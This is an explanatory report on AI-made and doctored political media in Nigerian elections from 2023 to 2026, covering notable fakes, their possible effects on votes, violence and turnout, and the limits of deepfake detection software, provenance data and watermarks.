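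INEC's technology policy requires it to test technology, including AI, in "real electoral environments" and to approve a formal report on the pilot before using the technology nationwide. The Osun election in August was an obvious chance to test the detection platform. INEC may have done so, but it has not published a report.

The same policy limits INEC's choice of suppliers by calling for ownership of the source code and favouring software without recurring licence fees. Companies that sell access to their leading AI models usually keep control of the software and charge for use. INEC could make an exception or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. BusinessDay reports that Temitope Asama, a researcher at the Machine Learning Collective Africa, said at an Open Data Day event in 2026 that AI suppliers should publish documentation on their systems' accuracy,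 bias and limitations. The public could hold INEC's suppliers to that only if INEC named them.

In October, Meta, Google and Microsoft pledged to help INEC tackle false claims (Suleiman, 2026). INEC had earlier discussed cybersecurity and the protection of its cloud systems with Microsoft and Google. It has not announced a contract with any of the three companies to build its platform.

The companies and INEC also joined Rise Networks, the organiser, in launching an AI hackathon. Entrants could apply from 22 October to 12 November, and they must produce working tools to compete for a total of 10 million naira. The final is in Lagos on 16 December, and selected projects will receive technical support afterwards, according to Suleiman (2026), in *INEC, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Rise Networks launch AI hackathon*. The final is one month before the presidential vote, so INEC would struggle to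 pilot a winning tool in a real election and approve the report before then, though the developers could release the tool to the public themselves.

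## What fakes have Nigerian voters met, and what harm do such fakes do?

Nigerian voters have come across doctored recordings, old videos with false captions, AI-made pictures of politicians and one famous tape that may be real. Fact-checkers have exposed many of the fakes, sometimes within a day. The harm they did is much less clear, because view counts show how widely a fake spread but not how many people believed it or voted differently because of it.

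### The Atiku recording

On 24 February 2023, the day before the presidential election, a recording spread on Twitter (now X) and WhatsApp. In it, Atiku, then the People's Democratic Party (PDP) candidate, seemed to be planning to rig the vote. Two other voices sounded like his running mate, Ifeanyi Okowa, and Aminu Tambuwal, the state governor who led his campaign council. One post claimed that the men planned to give INEC money.

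TheCable checked the recording the same day. Someone had spliced together clips of old speeches, as Shibayan (2023) explained in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*. The conversation was incoherent, the background noise kept changing, and the word "rig" was not in any of the three men's voices.

CDD Fact Check, the fact-checking site of a research group called the Centre for Democracy and Development (CDD), reached the same verdict in *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections*. Both teams used the detection tool Deepware, which rated the recording more than 90 per cent manipulated in one check and 97 per cent fake in the other. Because both scores came from one tool, they do not independently confirm each other. The joins and mismatched voices that TheCable's checkers heard are better evidence.

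The Atiku recording was fake, but accounts still differ on how the forger made it. Leadership's *Viral Atiku audio tech expert fingers cloning of voices* quotes a technology expert who blamed AI software that imitates voices. TheCable called the recording a deepfake but described editing that needs no AI, which would make the recording a cheap fake.

In a similar recording that appeared after the vote, former president Olusegun Obasanjo seemed to reject the result as stolen and call for protests. TheCable's *Circulating audio of Obasanjo, Donald Duke was doctored to mislead Nigerians* reports that the post had about 550,800 views but the audio had only about 111,800 plays. So in roughly four out of five views, people scrolled past the post or read the caption without listening.

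### The "Yes Daddy" tape

On 1 April 2023, five weeks after the presidential election, the news site Peoples Gazette published what it called a leaked phone call between Obi and David Oyedepo, the founder of a large church. A voice like Obi's asks Oyedepo to rally Christian voters and calls the election "a religious war". BusinessDay reported Twitter figures showing that the recording had more than 10.3 million views by 10 April.

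Obi's team gave conflicting accounts of the recording, according to The ICIR's *Obi's camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation*. Kenneth Okonkwo, a campaign spokesman, treated it as a genuine private conversation and defended what Obi said in it. Another spokesperson, Ndi Kato, called it doctored, and Obi's media office called it a deepfake. The campaign then disowned Okonkwo's statement. Obi himself said the call was fake. Oyedepo told his congregation that he had never campaigned for anyone, which does not directly deny that the call took place.

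PRNigeria (2023) investigated and concluded that the tape was "to a very large extent" factual. Its team did four things:

- It compared the voices with known recordings of both men, using free speech-recognition software, and got scores of 93 per cent for Obi and 84 per cent for Oyedepo.
- It ran the audio through Deepware, which found no sign of AI.
- It sent the audio to three voice experts, whom it did not name, and all three judged the voices genuine.
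- It checked details in the conversation. The speaker says he is in Onitsha, for example, and Obi had posted on 23 February that he had just arrived there.

These checks are not equally strong. A good clone would score highly on a voice comparison, and PRNigeria noted that AI can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. Obi's location was public, so a forger could have known it too. The experts' opinion would be the strongest evidence, but nobody else can assess it without their names or methods. The ICIR, a Nigerian investigative newsroom, also reported that Deepware found no alteration, but added that the tool's effectiveness was in question. PRNigeria opened its article by stating that Obi had been "caught on tape", before describing any test.

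Peoples Gazette stood by the audio but suspended the reporter over his conduct online, according to Prime Business Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives*. Obi's lawyers threatened to sue. In September 2025 Tanko Yunusa, who coordinates Obi's supporters' movement, said that declining to spend years in court "does not equate to guilt", according to Peoples Gazette (2025), which has an obvious interest in the story. A trial might have forced both sides to produce evidence about where the file came from. Without one, the tape's authenticity is probably best treated as unresolved, and Obi is a candidate again in January.

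### Candidates and militants

Most of the posts that tied candidates to armed groups in the 2023 campaign were much simpler. In July 2022 influencers shared a photograph of Kashim Shettima, Tinubu's running mate, eating with men they described as members of Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group. BBC's *Nigeria elections 2023* used a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and found that the men were nomadic Fulani parents whose children Shettima had enrolled in schools in 2017. Daily Trust separately traced the photograph to November 2017. The picture was real and only the caption was false, so this was a cheap fake.

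A month later, influencers claimed that Obi took orders from the Indigenous People of Biafra (IPOB), a separatist group that Nigeria classes as terrorist. The BBC reported that they offered no evidence, and Obi's party denied the claim. The lack of evidence does not disprove it. Reno Omokri, a former presidential aide with more than two million followers, stood by the claim and said that nobody in the PDP had paid him. After the election, another picture showed Obi beside Simon Ekpa, a Biafran separatist living in Finland. In an article carried by allAfrica, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check found that the picture was manipulated.

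Insiders from two parties told the BBC that parties paid influencers for false stories about opponents, in one case up to 20 million naira (about $45,000 at the time). One politician described attaching photographs from East African war zones in the 1990s to posts about killings in Nigeria, because angry people share more. The main parties did not answer the BBC's questions. HumAngle's *Nigeria's 2023 Elections And The Undercurrents Of Coordinated Internet Campaigns*, which analyses thousands of posts, also found artificially promoted hashtags and automated accounts.

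The photograph of Shettima and the written claim about Obi were not deepfakes, though later accounts have made them sound more technological than they were. Deutsche Welle's article of 25 November 2026, republished by allAfrica, describes "deepfakes" that linked candidates to terrorism before the 2023 vote.

### AI-made politicians since 2024

By mid-2025 the AI-made material was much easier to find. Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria's 2027 elections* describes X, TikTok and Facebook accounts that were trying out fabricated political content. Its authors recorded how far some of the posts travelled:

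| What the post showed | Date posted | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Obi having tea with Sani Abacha, the late military ruler | 10 July 2025 | About 134,000 in eight days |
| Tinubu promising petrol at 100 naira a litre | 5 March 2024 | 91,200 by July 2025 |
| Donald Trump discussing Nigeria's oil, politics and army | 23 May 2025 | 421,500 |
| Trump announcing changes to immigration rules for Nigerians | Not given | 871,000 |

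The picture of Obi with Abacha appeared on the day Obi denied ever meeting the general. A second account then posted a video based on the picture, and Dubawa found that the account had published many other AI-made images that seemed designed to malign Obi. Some users believed the meeting was real and called Obi a liar. Obi's supporters blamed Atiku's followers, though Dubawa found no proof of who was responsible. A near-identical picture of Tinubu with Abacha had also circulated.

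The petrol clip shows that deepfakes and cheap fakes can be hard to tell apart. The footage of Tinubu came from a real event in February 2023, and someone had replaced the sound. Dubawa called the voiceover manipulated but did not say whether AI had produced it.

Much of the material was comedy, such as a fistfight between Tinubu and Obasanjo. Dubawa argued that such jokes still do damage because together they make people so cynical that they doubt real news too. That may be right, but the investigation did not test it. It also did not show that parties paid the accounts.

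Longer fakes are now possible too. *The rise of deepfakes and the fight for digital truth* (Emudianughe, 2025) describes a 49-minute video that appeared on YouTube on 30 May 2025, in which Obi seemed to give a passionate speech to Burkina Faso's military leader, Ibrahim Traoré.

In 2026, VeryDarkMan, a popular activist and influencer, shared a recording that the presidency called fabricated. Development Diaries' *Nigeria Wants to Fight AI Deepfakes Before 2027* reports that some social media users also suspected AI. ITEdgeNews' *Deepfakes and Nigeria Politics* says millions of Nigerians encountered the audio within hours but gives no source for the figure. The presidency may well be right, but its denial, like Obi's in 2023, is not independent evidence of fabrication.

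### Rally crowds and recycled videos in the 2026 campaign

Big crowds suggest popularity, and campaigns have exaggerated them for years. According to Dubawa's *2019 photos recirculated to depict massive turnout for Tinubu in Katsina*, supporters of Tinubu's All Progressives Congress (APC) passed off older pictures as new after a rally in Katsina in February 2023. With AI, a campaign can generate a picture of a larger crowd instead of finding an old photograph of one.

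Tinubu held a rally in Plateau State on 14 November 2026. The next day one of his media aides, Dada Olusegun, posted an image on X that appeared to show a huge crowd. allAfrica's *Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally* (2026) reports that users accused him of sharing an AI-generated picture and that some posted footage of empty seats at the venue. The image later disappeared, according to NigerianEye's *Presidency Allegedly Deletes Tinubu's Jos Rally Photo* (2026). Idakwo's *Atiku Lampoons Tinubu Over Alleged AI Enhanced Rally Photo* (2026) reports that Atiku's campaign mocked the president and said its own crowd in Potiskum had needed no digital enhancement.

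The accusation is plausible but not proven. Empty seats in one part of a stadium at one moment do not rule out a crowd elsewhere or later, and taking down a picture does not prove it was fake. Comparing the image with other photographs taken from the same spot would be a stronger check. Lois Ugbede, an assistant editor at Dubawa, told Deutsche Welle that parties were already using inflated crowds to show support, so fact-checkers regard this as a pattern rather than just one aide's mistake.

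Atiku's supporters also benefited that November from a false crowd that required no AI. Facebook posts presented a video as a rally for him in the south-west. The video showed a concert organised by supporters of Seyi Makinde, the governor of Oyo State, according to Africa Check's *Video of Nigeria's APM Event Falsely Shared As Rally* (2026).

Old videos also keep resurfacing. In July 2026 users shared a 2024 interview in which a former APC vice chairman seemed to say that the party could win in 2027 only by rigging (allAfrica, *Interview With Former Vice Chair of Nigeria's Ruling APC*, 2026). In August a 2023 video of the politician Ned Nwoko campaigning for Atiku circulated as new (allAfrica, *Old Video of Nigerian Politician Ned Nwoko Campaigning*, 2026). In June the Abuja police disowned a video of Obi addressing officers. They said that someone had altered footage from 2024, when police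 went to his party's headquarters during a leadership dispute (allAfrica, *FCT Police Debunk Altered Viral Video of Peter Obi, Order Investigation*, 2026).

The 2026 state elections showed what voters may see in January. In Ekiti, CDD Fact Check examined an AI-generated image of people supposedly waiting to sell their votes, a video said to show violence hours before polls opened, and claims that voters had received bread and other food. Amupitan told editors that the Osun election had been "a single-state exercise", while the 2027 elections cover the whole country.

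### Are foreigners behind any of it?

Foreign firms have worked on Nigerian elections. ODI's *Influencers and incumbency* reports that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, and Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors, took part in disinformation against Muhammadu Buhari in 2015. CDD West Africa's *CDD EAC Disinformation Brief* reports that a third firm, Archimedes, ran a campaign in 2019, but that most such operations were domestic, run by party activists and influencers at home and in the diaspora.

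The evidence of foreign involvement is weaker for 2025 and 2026. Dubawa took the fake Trump videos as a sign that foreign actors were shaping Nigerian debate, but a Nigerian with a phone could have made them for advertising money or for fun. Dubawa also mentioned Iranian proxy accounts and Russian payments to African influencers, but did not link either to a particular fake about the coming election.

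Such a link can be hard to prove, as it was in Burkina Faso. After the coup of September 2022, videos showed AI-made avatars, presented as pan-African activists, urging people to support the army. Investigators suspected a connection with Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, but could not prove it (Gerhäusser and Schwikowski, 2025, *AI disinformation could threaten Africa's elections*).

### Which are more common, deepfakes or cheap fakes?

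Cheap fakes were more common than deepfakes in the 2023 campaign, according to Hannah Ajakaiye, who founded the Nigerian fact-checking project FactsMatterNG and spent the campaign on this work. She said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024) that more people could make cheap fakes, while deepfakes took skill and access to the right tools. She thought, however, that deepfakes had more effect on public debate. Her examples included videos in which Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Trump seemed to endorse Obi. She gave no counts for either kind.

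Africa Check has similarly called cheap fakes and other old forms of deception the bigger threat in Africa, despite the excitement about AI. Its three Nigerian checks described above, from July to November 2026, fit that view because they all concern real footage with a false date or caption.

A few checks cannot show the real proportion of each kind of fake, though. Fact-checkers usually choose posts that are spreading fast or could do harm. Old footage is also easier to expose because a checker can find the original, so it may be overrepresented among published verdicts.

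The balance has probably shifted toward deepfakes since 2023. Ajakaiye attributed their shortage to the skill they required, and free tools have since removed most of that barrier. Ugbede said in November that AI-driven disinformation was "becoming commonplace". Akintunde Babatunde, who heads CJID, the group that runs Dubawa, described the change in similar terms in October. Babatunde (2026) writes in *AI and the Rise of Synthetic Media* that Nigeria has lived with propaganda for decades, and that AI changes how much convincing material costs to produce and how far it can travel.

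### The four fakes INEC fears most

Amupitan told the editors' conference on 24 September which fakes he expected in 2027, as Innocent reported. He named four:

- **A video of an official announcing results.** Between the close of voting and the official declaration, there is no genuine announcement of a winner for voters to compare it with.
- **Cloned audio of someone ordering the manipulation of voting devices.** Voters would hear proof of rigging, and some polling staff might take the order as real.
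- **A forged letter postponing the election.** Nigerians have reason to take one seriously, because INEC really did postpone the 2019 presidential election by a week, only hours before polls were due to open.
- **An altered result sheet.** A voter could compare it with the scan on IReV, but only after the presiding officer has uploaded the genuine sheet.

Two of the four do not need AI, since anyone with ordinary image-editing software can change a figure on a photographed form or put a new date on an INEC letterhead. AI makes both jobs quicker and helps a forger produce hundreds of different sheets instead of one.

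The four fakes on Amupitan's list all imitate election officials and paperwork, whereas the well-known fakes of 2023 to 2026 were about candidates, their friends and their crowds. Dapo Olorunyomi, the publisher of Premium Times, also warned about fabricated results at a lecture in September, according to allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026). Karen Allen of the Institute for Security Studies and Christopher Nehring of Germany's cyberintelligence institute studied AI disinformation around elections in Africa and Europe. They found that most campaigns aimed to undermine electoral authorities and the electoral process, Gerhäusser and Schwikowski report.

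### Do election fakes change votes?

It is hard to show that a fake changed an election. A researcher would need to know how many voters saw it, how many believed it, and how many of those switched candidates or stayed home because of it. The third figure is the hardest to get, because nobody can rerun the election without the fake.

Ajakaiye believed, based on how widely the Atiku recording spread, that it influenced perceptions. She thought it worked mainly through confirmation bias, convincing people who already expected politicians to rig elections. But if most of those who believed it already distrusted Atiku, it would have lost him few votes, and Tinubu beat him by about 1.8 million. TheCable could see from Twitter that thousands of people had apparently heard the recording, but it had no such figure for WhatsApp, so the total audience size is unknown.

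The best-known foreign case also lacks evidence that a fake changed the result. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, a leading candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. His party had led in the polls but lost, and commentators wondered whether this was the first election decided by a deepfake. Dubawa's account rightly calls this speculation. Polls can be wrong, and voters can change their minds in the last days for other reasons.

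How widely a fake is shared is also a poor measure of how many voters it persuades. In South Africa in 2024, a deepfake of Trump endorsing former president Jacob Zuma's new party was the most-shared AI content of the election, according to Allen and Nehring. But Zuma's supporters may have done much of the sharing, and a post that pleases people who have already decided wins few new votes. The same could be true of the fake endorsements of Obi, which Ajakaiye thought came from Obi's followers.

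Survey figures on fake news need careful interpretation. Dubawa cited figures suggesting that about 75 per cent of Nigerians come across misleading information online and 68 per cent admit to having believed and acted on fake news, but it did not name the studies. "Acted on" could mean voting differently or merely forwarding a message. Respondents can also report only the fakes they later recognised.

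Findings from abroad could overstate or understate the harm that fakes do in Nigeria. Allen and Nehring observed that deepfakes and cheap fakes spread comparatively little in many African countries because internet access is expensive or missing. That should limit their direct reach in rural Nigeria. But the BBC found that false stories often moved from Twitter to news programmes and then to conversation in the street, so a voter without a smartphone can still hear the claim without seeing the picture and being able to check it for flaws.

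Three Nigerian conditions could make a fake more damaging than it would be in Slovakia. Private WhatsApp messages, which Ajakaiye identified as the main route for audio deepfakes, are difficult for outsiders to monitor. Confidence in INEC is low, so voters may not believe it when it denies a fake. And a candidate needs a quarter of the vote in each of two-thirds of the states, so a fake aimed at one state could matter even if its nationwide effect was small. How much these conditions add to the harm is unknown. A study in Europe or the United States could suggest how a fake persuades viewers, but it would be a poor guide to how many votes a fake would change in Kano or Enugu.

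### Doubt about real evidence

In Deutsche Welle's article, Babatunde said "the deeper danger" was that people who know how convincing AI fakes can be may stop trusting real material. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording of their words or actions as AI, and voters who have seen good fakes will find the excuse easier to accept. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend.

Amupitan reached much the same conclusion in September. He said the main danger was the "systemic destruction of public trust" rather than belief in one falsehood. That loss of trust, he said, could leave Nigerians doubting even genuine results.

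Nigerian politicians have already used claims of manipulation as an excuse. Ajakaiye described a former state governor who appeared on video receiving bribes and said that someone had manipulated the footage. In the 2023 campaign, Tinubu stumbled over his words at a town hall meeting, and his media team said the clip was manipulated, but Ajakaiye said it was not. Reuters found that another video, in which Tinubu seemed to give an incoherent answer at Chatham House in London, was fake. His team's denial was easier to believe because both real and fake clips of him speaking poorly were circulating.

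Ajakaiye also counted Obi's denial of the "Yes Daddy" tape as a case of the liar's dividend. That depends on the tape being genuine, which is still disputed. If someone forged it, Obi had the opposite problem, because he was telling the truth and many people refused to believe him.

Babatunde gives the example of a lawmaker who recently made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then claimed that the clips were manipulated. Deutsche Welle did not name the lawmaker or say where and when the rally took place. Without those details, nobody can look for other recordings or question witnesses, so the example cannot yet count as evidence for his argument.

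Videos had also spread of crowds at Tinubu's events chanting in Hausa that they did not want him. Three days later, on 28 November, Ibrahim Masari, the president's adviser on political matters, told the broadcaster DCL Hausa that AI had produced the footage. He maintained this when the interviewer asked directly whether the people in the clips were real, according to NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026). He offered no proof in that account. He could still be right about some of the clips, since adding a chant to a real crowd is a simple edit. But this claim is easier to test, because public rallies have thousands of witnesses, many of them filming. If several people filming independently from different places recorded the same chant, his explanation fails.

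This possibility of checking is the best reason to doubt that the liar's dividend will always be large. The dividend should be smallest for events that many people saw, and largest for private phone calls and meetings, where a single recording is the only evidence. A denial can also fail because the speaker's own side contradicts it, as nearly happened to Obi when his spokesman accepted the tape as genuine.

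Ajakaiye and Babatunde's examples show that politicians use the excuse of blaming AI, but not how often it works. An experiment could measure that by showing the same genuine clip to two similar groups of voters, telling only one group that the politician blames AI, and comparing their opinions afterwards. Even a careful result from another country might not apply well to Nigeria, because whether the excuse works depends on how much voters trust those who could contradict it, such as journalists, courts and INEC.

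INEC's warnings about fakes can also make real evidence easier to deny. Suppose a voter films a real official changing a result sheet in January. After months of warnings about fabricated videos of election staff, the official can claim that the video is one of them, and the losing side can equally dismiss a genuine result sheet as AI-generated. INEC cannot stop warning about fakes, but it would be wise to explain just as often how people can tell that something is authentic.

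### Violence

A fake can do its worst damage without changing any votes. In June 2025 gunmen killed more than 100 people in Yelwata, in Benue State, where farmers and herders have long been in conflict. Days later a video styled as a news broadcast showed soldiers guarding cattle there, and its presenter claimed that the army valued cows above human lives. PRNigeria established that the video was fake. Dubawa found that by then it had spread from WhatsApp to Telegram, and a woman from Yelwata had seen it on Facebook.

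The video could have provoked revenge because it combined a real massacre, a familiar grievance and a group to blame. Dubawa did not report any attack that followed it, so the video is evidence only that a deepfake could lead to killings.

Plain text can carry the same risk. On 20 May 2025, a two-sentence post with no picture claimed in a Facebook group of more than 365,000 members that a Fulani man had stabbed Obi at a hotel in Abuja, and hinted at a plot involving people close to Tinubu. allAfrica's *No, Nigerian Politician Peter Obi Was Not Stabbed in Abuja* debunked the story, which set one ethnic group and one party against another.

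The most dangerous time is probably after the polls close. Before the 2023 vote, Idayat Hassan, then CDD's director, told DW that fake results could lead people to "take up arms to protest" because they build on stories voters have already heard. Even a mediocre forgery could convince people who had been told for months that the other side would cheat.

### Lower turnout

Fakes can also keep voters at home, which may be easier than changing their minds. If a voter hears of gunmen at the polling unit, even a small chance that the report is true may make staying home seem sensible.

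IPOB's stay-at-home orders have made false calls to stay away from the polls a real worry in the south-east. Before the 2023 election, people shared old footage of a crowd chanting against voting as if it showed IPOB threatening a new boycott. CDD Fact Check's *This is an old video, it doesn't show IPOB threatening election boycott* corrects this. On election day, Ekpa, the separatist in Finland, posted a video claiming that Obi had confirmed a lockdown, and the post gained more than 26,000 views. CDD Fact Check examines the claim in *Does video show Peter Obi confirming IPOB sit-at-home order on election day?* Obi won the south-east in 2023, so a false report of a lockdown there would have kept more of his voters at home than his rivals'.

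Whether fakes discourage voters in general is harder to establish. African Liberty's *Safeguarding Nigeria's Elections in the AI Era* cites a 2025 survey by TechCabal Insights and The Citizen in which 62 per cent of young Nigerians said that misinformation put them off taking part in politics. That figure is self-reported and covers every kind of false information. Turnout also halved between 2011 and 2023, but mostly before convincing deepfakes were easy to make, so deepfakes cannot explain much of the decline.

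Fakes could still make a low turnout worse. At the 2023 turnout rate, about 154 people would vote at an average polling unit, and a rumour that kept one in ten of them away would remove about 15 votes. That is enough to change the winner in a close unit, and if the rumour spread through one candidate's strongholds, that candidate would lose votes across many units.

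## How reliably can deepfakes be detected in Nigeria?

Detection software alone cannot settle whether a recording is fake. When researchers tested commercial tools on material from social media, the best judged 78 to 89 per cent of files correctly. Nobody appears to have published a test of detection software's accuracy on Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian Pidgin. Fact-checkers can also look for a record or hidden mark that a camera or AI program attached to the file, or investigate by hand who made the recording, where and when. Checking by hand is probably the most dependable method in Nigeria, but it can take weeks.

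### How detection software works

To build a deepfake detector, a developer trains a program on thousands of genuine and AI-made files. The program learns to spot small traces that AI generators can leave, such as a blurred edge around a swapped face or an odd pattern in the sound of a voice. It then gives each new file a score, and the user chooses the cut-off for flagging a file as fake. A stricter cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

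Detection software fails when a new generator leaves traces that were not in the software's training data. It can also rely on irrelevant features. If most of the fakes in its training set are MP3 files, for example, it may treat that format as a sign of forgery. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to shortcuts of this kind.

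Even a perfect detector would pass most cheap fakes as genuine, because it only judges whether AI made or altered the file.

### Tests on fakes from social media

The best-known test on real-world material is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. Journalists and other users had sent many of the files to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, because they suspected AI had been used. The material covers 52 languages, but nearly 79 per cent of it is in English.

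The researchers measured open-source detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine file. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each category, the table shows the open-source detector that did best on the new material and the accuracy of the best commercial detector.

| Type of file | Open-source AUC on older test sets | Same detector's AUC on the 2024 material | Best commercial accuracy |
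|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 86% |

The leading commercial audio detector missed 16 per cent of the fakes, and its other published scores imply that it also flagged roughly 7 per cent of the genuine recordings. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the test's labels partly depended on similar products. When the team's analysts could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

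The analysts also threw out files they could not classify, so the test might have excluded a recording like the "Yes Daddy" tape, which is the kind of file people want software to classify. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts are at least 90 per cent accurate, but they base this on how often two analysts agreed, and both analysts could have been wrong.

The software was less accurate on some common kinds of online material. Audio detectors that the team had retrained on part of the collection were about 18 per cent less accurate when music played in the background and 7 per cent less accurate for languages other than English. Video detectors performed poorly when objects or places had been altered rather than faces, so they could miss footage edited to make a rally crowd look bigger.

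The team kept only images and videos with realistic faces. Its results therefore do not cover forged INEC letters or altered result sheets, two of the four fakes that Amupitan expects.

Retraining on 60 per cent of the collection helped a great deal, bringing the best open-source audio detector to 86 per cent accuracy on the rest, close to the leading commercial detector. INEC might therefore benefit more from a good collection of genuine and fake Nigerian recordings than from an expensive foreign product.

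### Has the software caught up since 2024?

Research from 2026 gives little sign that deepfakes can be detected reliably. *DF26* (2026) tested two video detectors, which scored 94.3 and 92.3 out of 100 for AUC on an established set of face fakes. On videos from newer generators they scored 49.8 and 63.1, which means the first detector was in effect guessing. The test used videos from unfamiliar generators rather than clips that had spread online, but a forger in January will probably use a recent generator.

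*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews several tests and reports that simple changes to a file's quality defeat most open-source detectors. It also repeats a 2024 finding that no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy. Companies have updated their detectors since then, but the makers of generators have updated their products too. UK ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians partly because there is no failsafe way to tell when AI has made something, according to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026).

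Voters who ask a chatbot to spot deepfakes may do no better. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even material they had created themselves.

### Nigerian languages and accents

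Forgers already have tools that generate Nigerian voices. YarnGPT produces speech in Nigerian English, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin, according to Techsoma Africa. It was built for uses such as reading documents aloud, but forgers can also use it to voice a false announcement.

Detectors have much less training data in Nigerian languages than in English. *MLAAD* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2024), a large public collection of fake speech, held 286.5 hours of English in its September 2026 version, but only 1.8 hours each of Igbo and Yoruba, 1.5 hours of Hausa and no Pidgin. The team has not repeated its accuracy tests since the first version, so it has no results for the Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa speech added later.

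This collection is also difficult to use for Nigeria because the genuine recordings that accompany it are all in European languages. If a developer trained a detector on nothing else, every Hausa clip in its training data would be fake, and the detector could learn to treat Hausa itself as a sign of a fake. To avoid that, the developer would need genuine Hausa speech recorded in similar conditions.

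The closest thing to a test of deepfake detectors on a Nigerian language is probably one on Swahili, which is spoken in East Africa. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 free detectors on fake speech in 66 languages, of which Swahili was the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. The best detector caught 99.6 per cent of the Swahili fakes, the median detector 28 per cent and the worst 0.2 per cent.

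The near-perfect score doesn't show that the detector can tell fake speech from genuine speech, because Borodin and colleagues tested no genuine Swahili. A program that called everything fake would have scored 100 per cent. On the earlier test sets that the team used to choose the detector's cut-off, it wrongly flagged about 41 per cent of genuine speech as fake.

The test shows that a detector's performance can vary widely between languages. With the same speech generator, one detector's catch rate differed by 94 percentage points between English and Polish. Detectors did not always do better in English than in African languages. The middle detector caught only 13 per cent of the English fakes, a smaller share than in Swahili. INEC can therefore infer very little from a good score in English about how well a detector would work in Hausa or Igbo.

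A speaker's accent can also affect how often detectors mistake real speech for fake. *FairSSD* (2024) tested detectors on genuine English speech in five accents, none of them African. One detector's false alarm rate was about 52 percentage points higher for South Asian women than for Canadian women. Detectors might do better or worse on Nigerian English, so a Nigerian politician has good reason to ask how a detector performs on Nigerian accents before accepting its result for their own voice.

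### Voice notes and compression

Apps compress recordings to save data, which can remove the faint traces that detectors rely on. WhatsApp uses a format called Opus for voice notes. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that detectors performed poorly on Opus audio that still sounded fine to a listener, even at 256 kilobits per second, which is far higher quality than a voice note needs.

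More recent work suggests that ordinary compression is a moderate problem. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that MP3, AAC and Opus harmed detection less than neural codecs, a newer kind of compression in which AI rebuilds the sound. A genuine recording compressed with a neural codec carries some of the same traces as a cloned voice, which helps explain why detectors confuse the two.

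Developers can also train detectors to handle compressed audio. One detector designed for poor phone and internet connections had an error rate of 0.29 per cent on Opus audio in the laboratory, according to *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025). This is encouraging, but a voice note in a Nigerian campaign may have loud music behind it, and someone may have played it on one phone and recorded it on another. No published test seems to have used Nigerian speech sent through WhatsApp.

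### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is a record of where a file came from. A camera or editing program calculates a digital fingerprint of the picture or sound and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The main technical standard is C2PA.

Checking a file's signed record works well when the record survives, but a screenshot or a new recording of the screen creates a new file without it, and many apps remove such data when users upload a picture. Most phones at Nigerian polling units probably won't attach a signed record at all. A missing record is therefore no evidence of forgery. Nor does a valid record prove that what the picture shows is real, because a camera can sign a photograph of a fake on a computer screen.

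A watermark is a pattern that an AI generator hides in a file's pixels or sound, which people don't notice but matching software can detect. Finding one is strong evidence that AI made at least part of the file, but a file without one may still be fake, because the forger may have used a generator that doesn't add watermarks. Trimming a recording, compressing it or adding noise can also damage the watermark. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) includes all three among the conditions that watermarks and detection software need to withstand.

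Provenance data could be more useful to INEC for authenticating its own announcements than for catching forgers. If INEC signed every official video, a newsroom could check within seconds whether a clip came from the commission. Voters who received the same clip on WhatsApp would still have to find the original, because sharing the clip might remove the signature.

### Checking by hand

Human checkers start by asking who first posted the file, whether the speaker was in that place on that day, and whether another recording of the event exists. Journalists used this method to trace the photograph of Shettima with supposed militants to 2017. The questions do not depend on the technology, so they work equally well on deepfakes and cheap fakes.

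Dubawa's *the growing threat of audio deepfakes* describes how its team checked suspicious recordings before Ghana's December 2024 election. The team tried three detection tools, which gave inconsistent results. It then listened to earlier interviews to compare each politician's intonation and habits of speech, and concluded that the recordings were manipulated.

Kunle Adebajo, head of investigations at the Nigerian news site HumAngle, told Dubawa that before trusting a detection tool, journalists should try it on one file they know is real and one they know is AI-made. This test is easy and sensible, but with two files journalists can identify only a very bad tool. Adebajo also recommends asking language experts whether the accent and dialect fit the speaker. For a fake in Igbo or Hausa, an expert may be more useful than software trained mostly on English.

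Background sound is another clue. Sam Ojo, an audio editor, would be suspicious of a recording supposedly made in a market if it were too quiet. But Silas Jonathan, who manages digital investigations at CJID's centre for studying disinformation, pointed out in the same article that a forger can add market noise.

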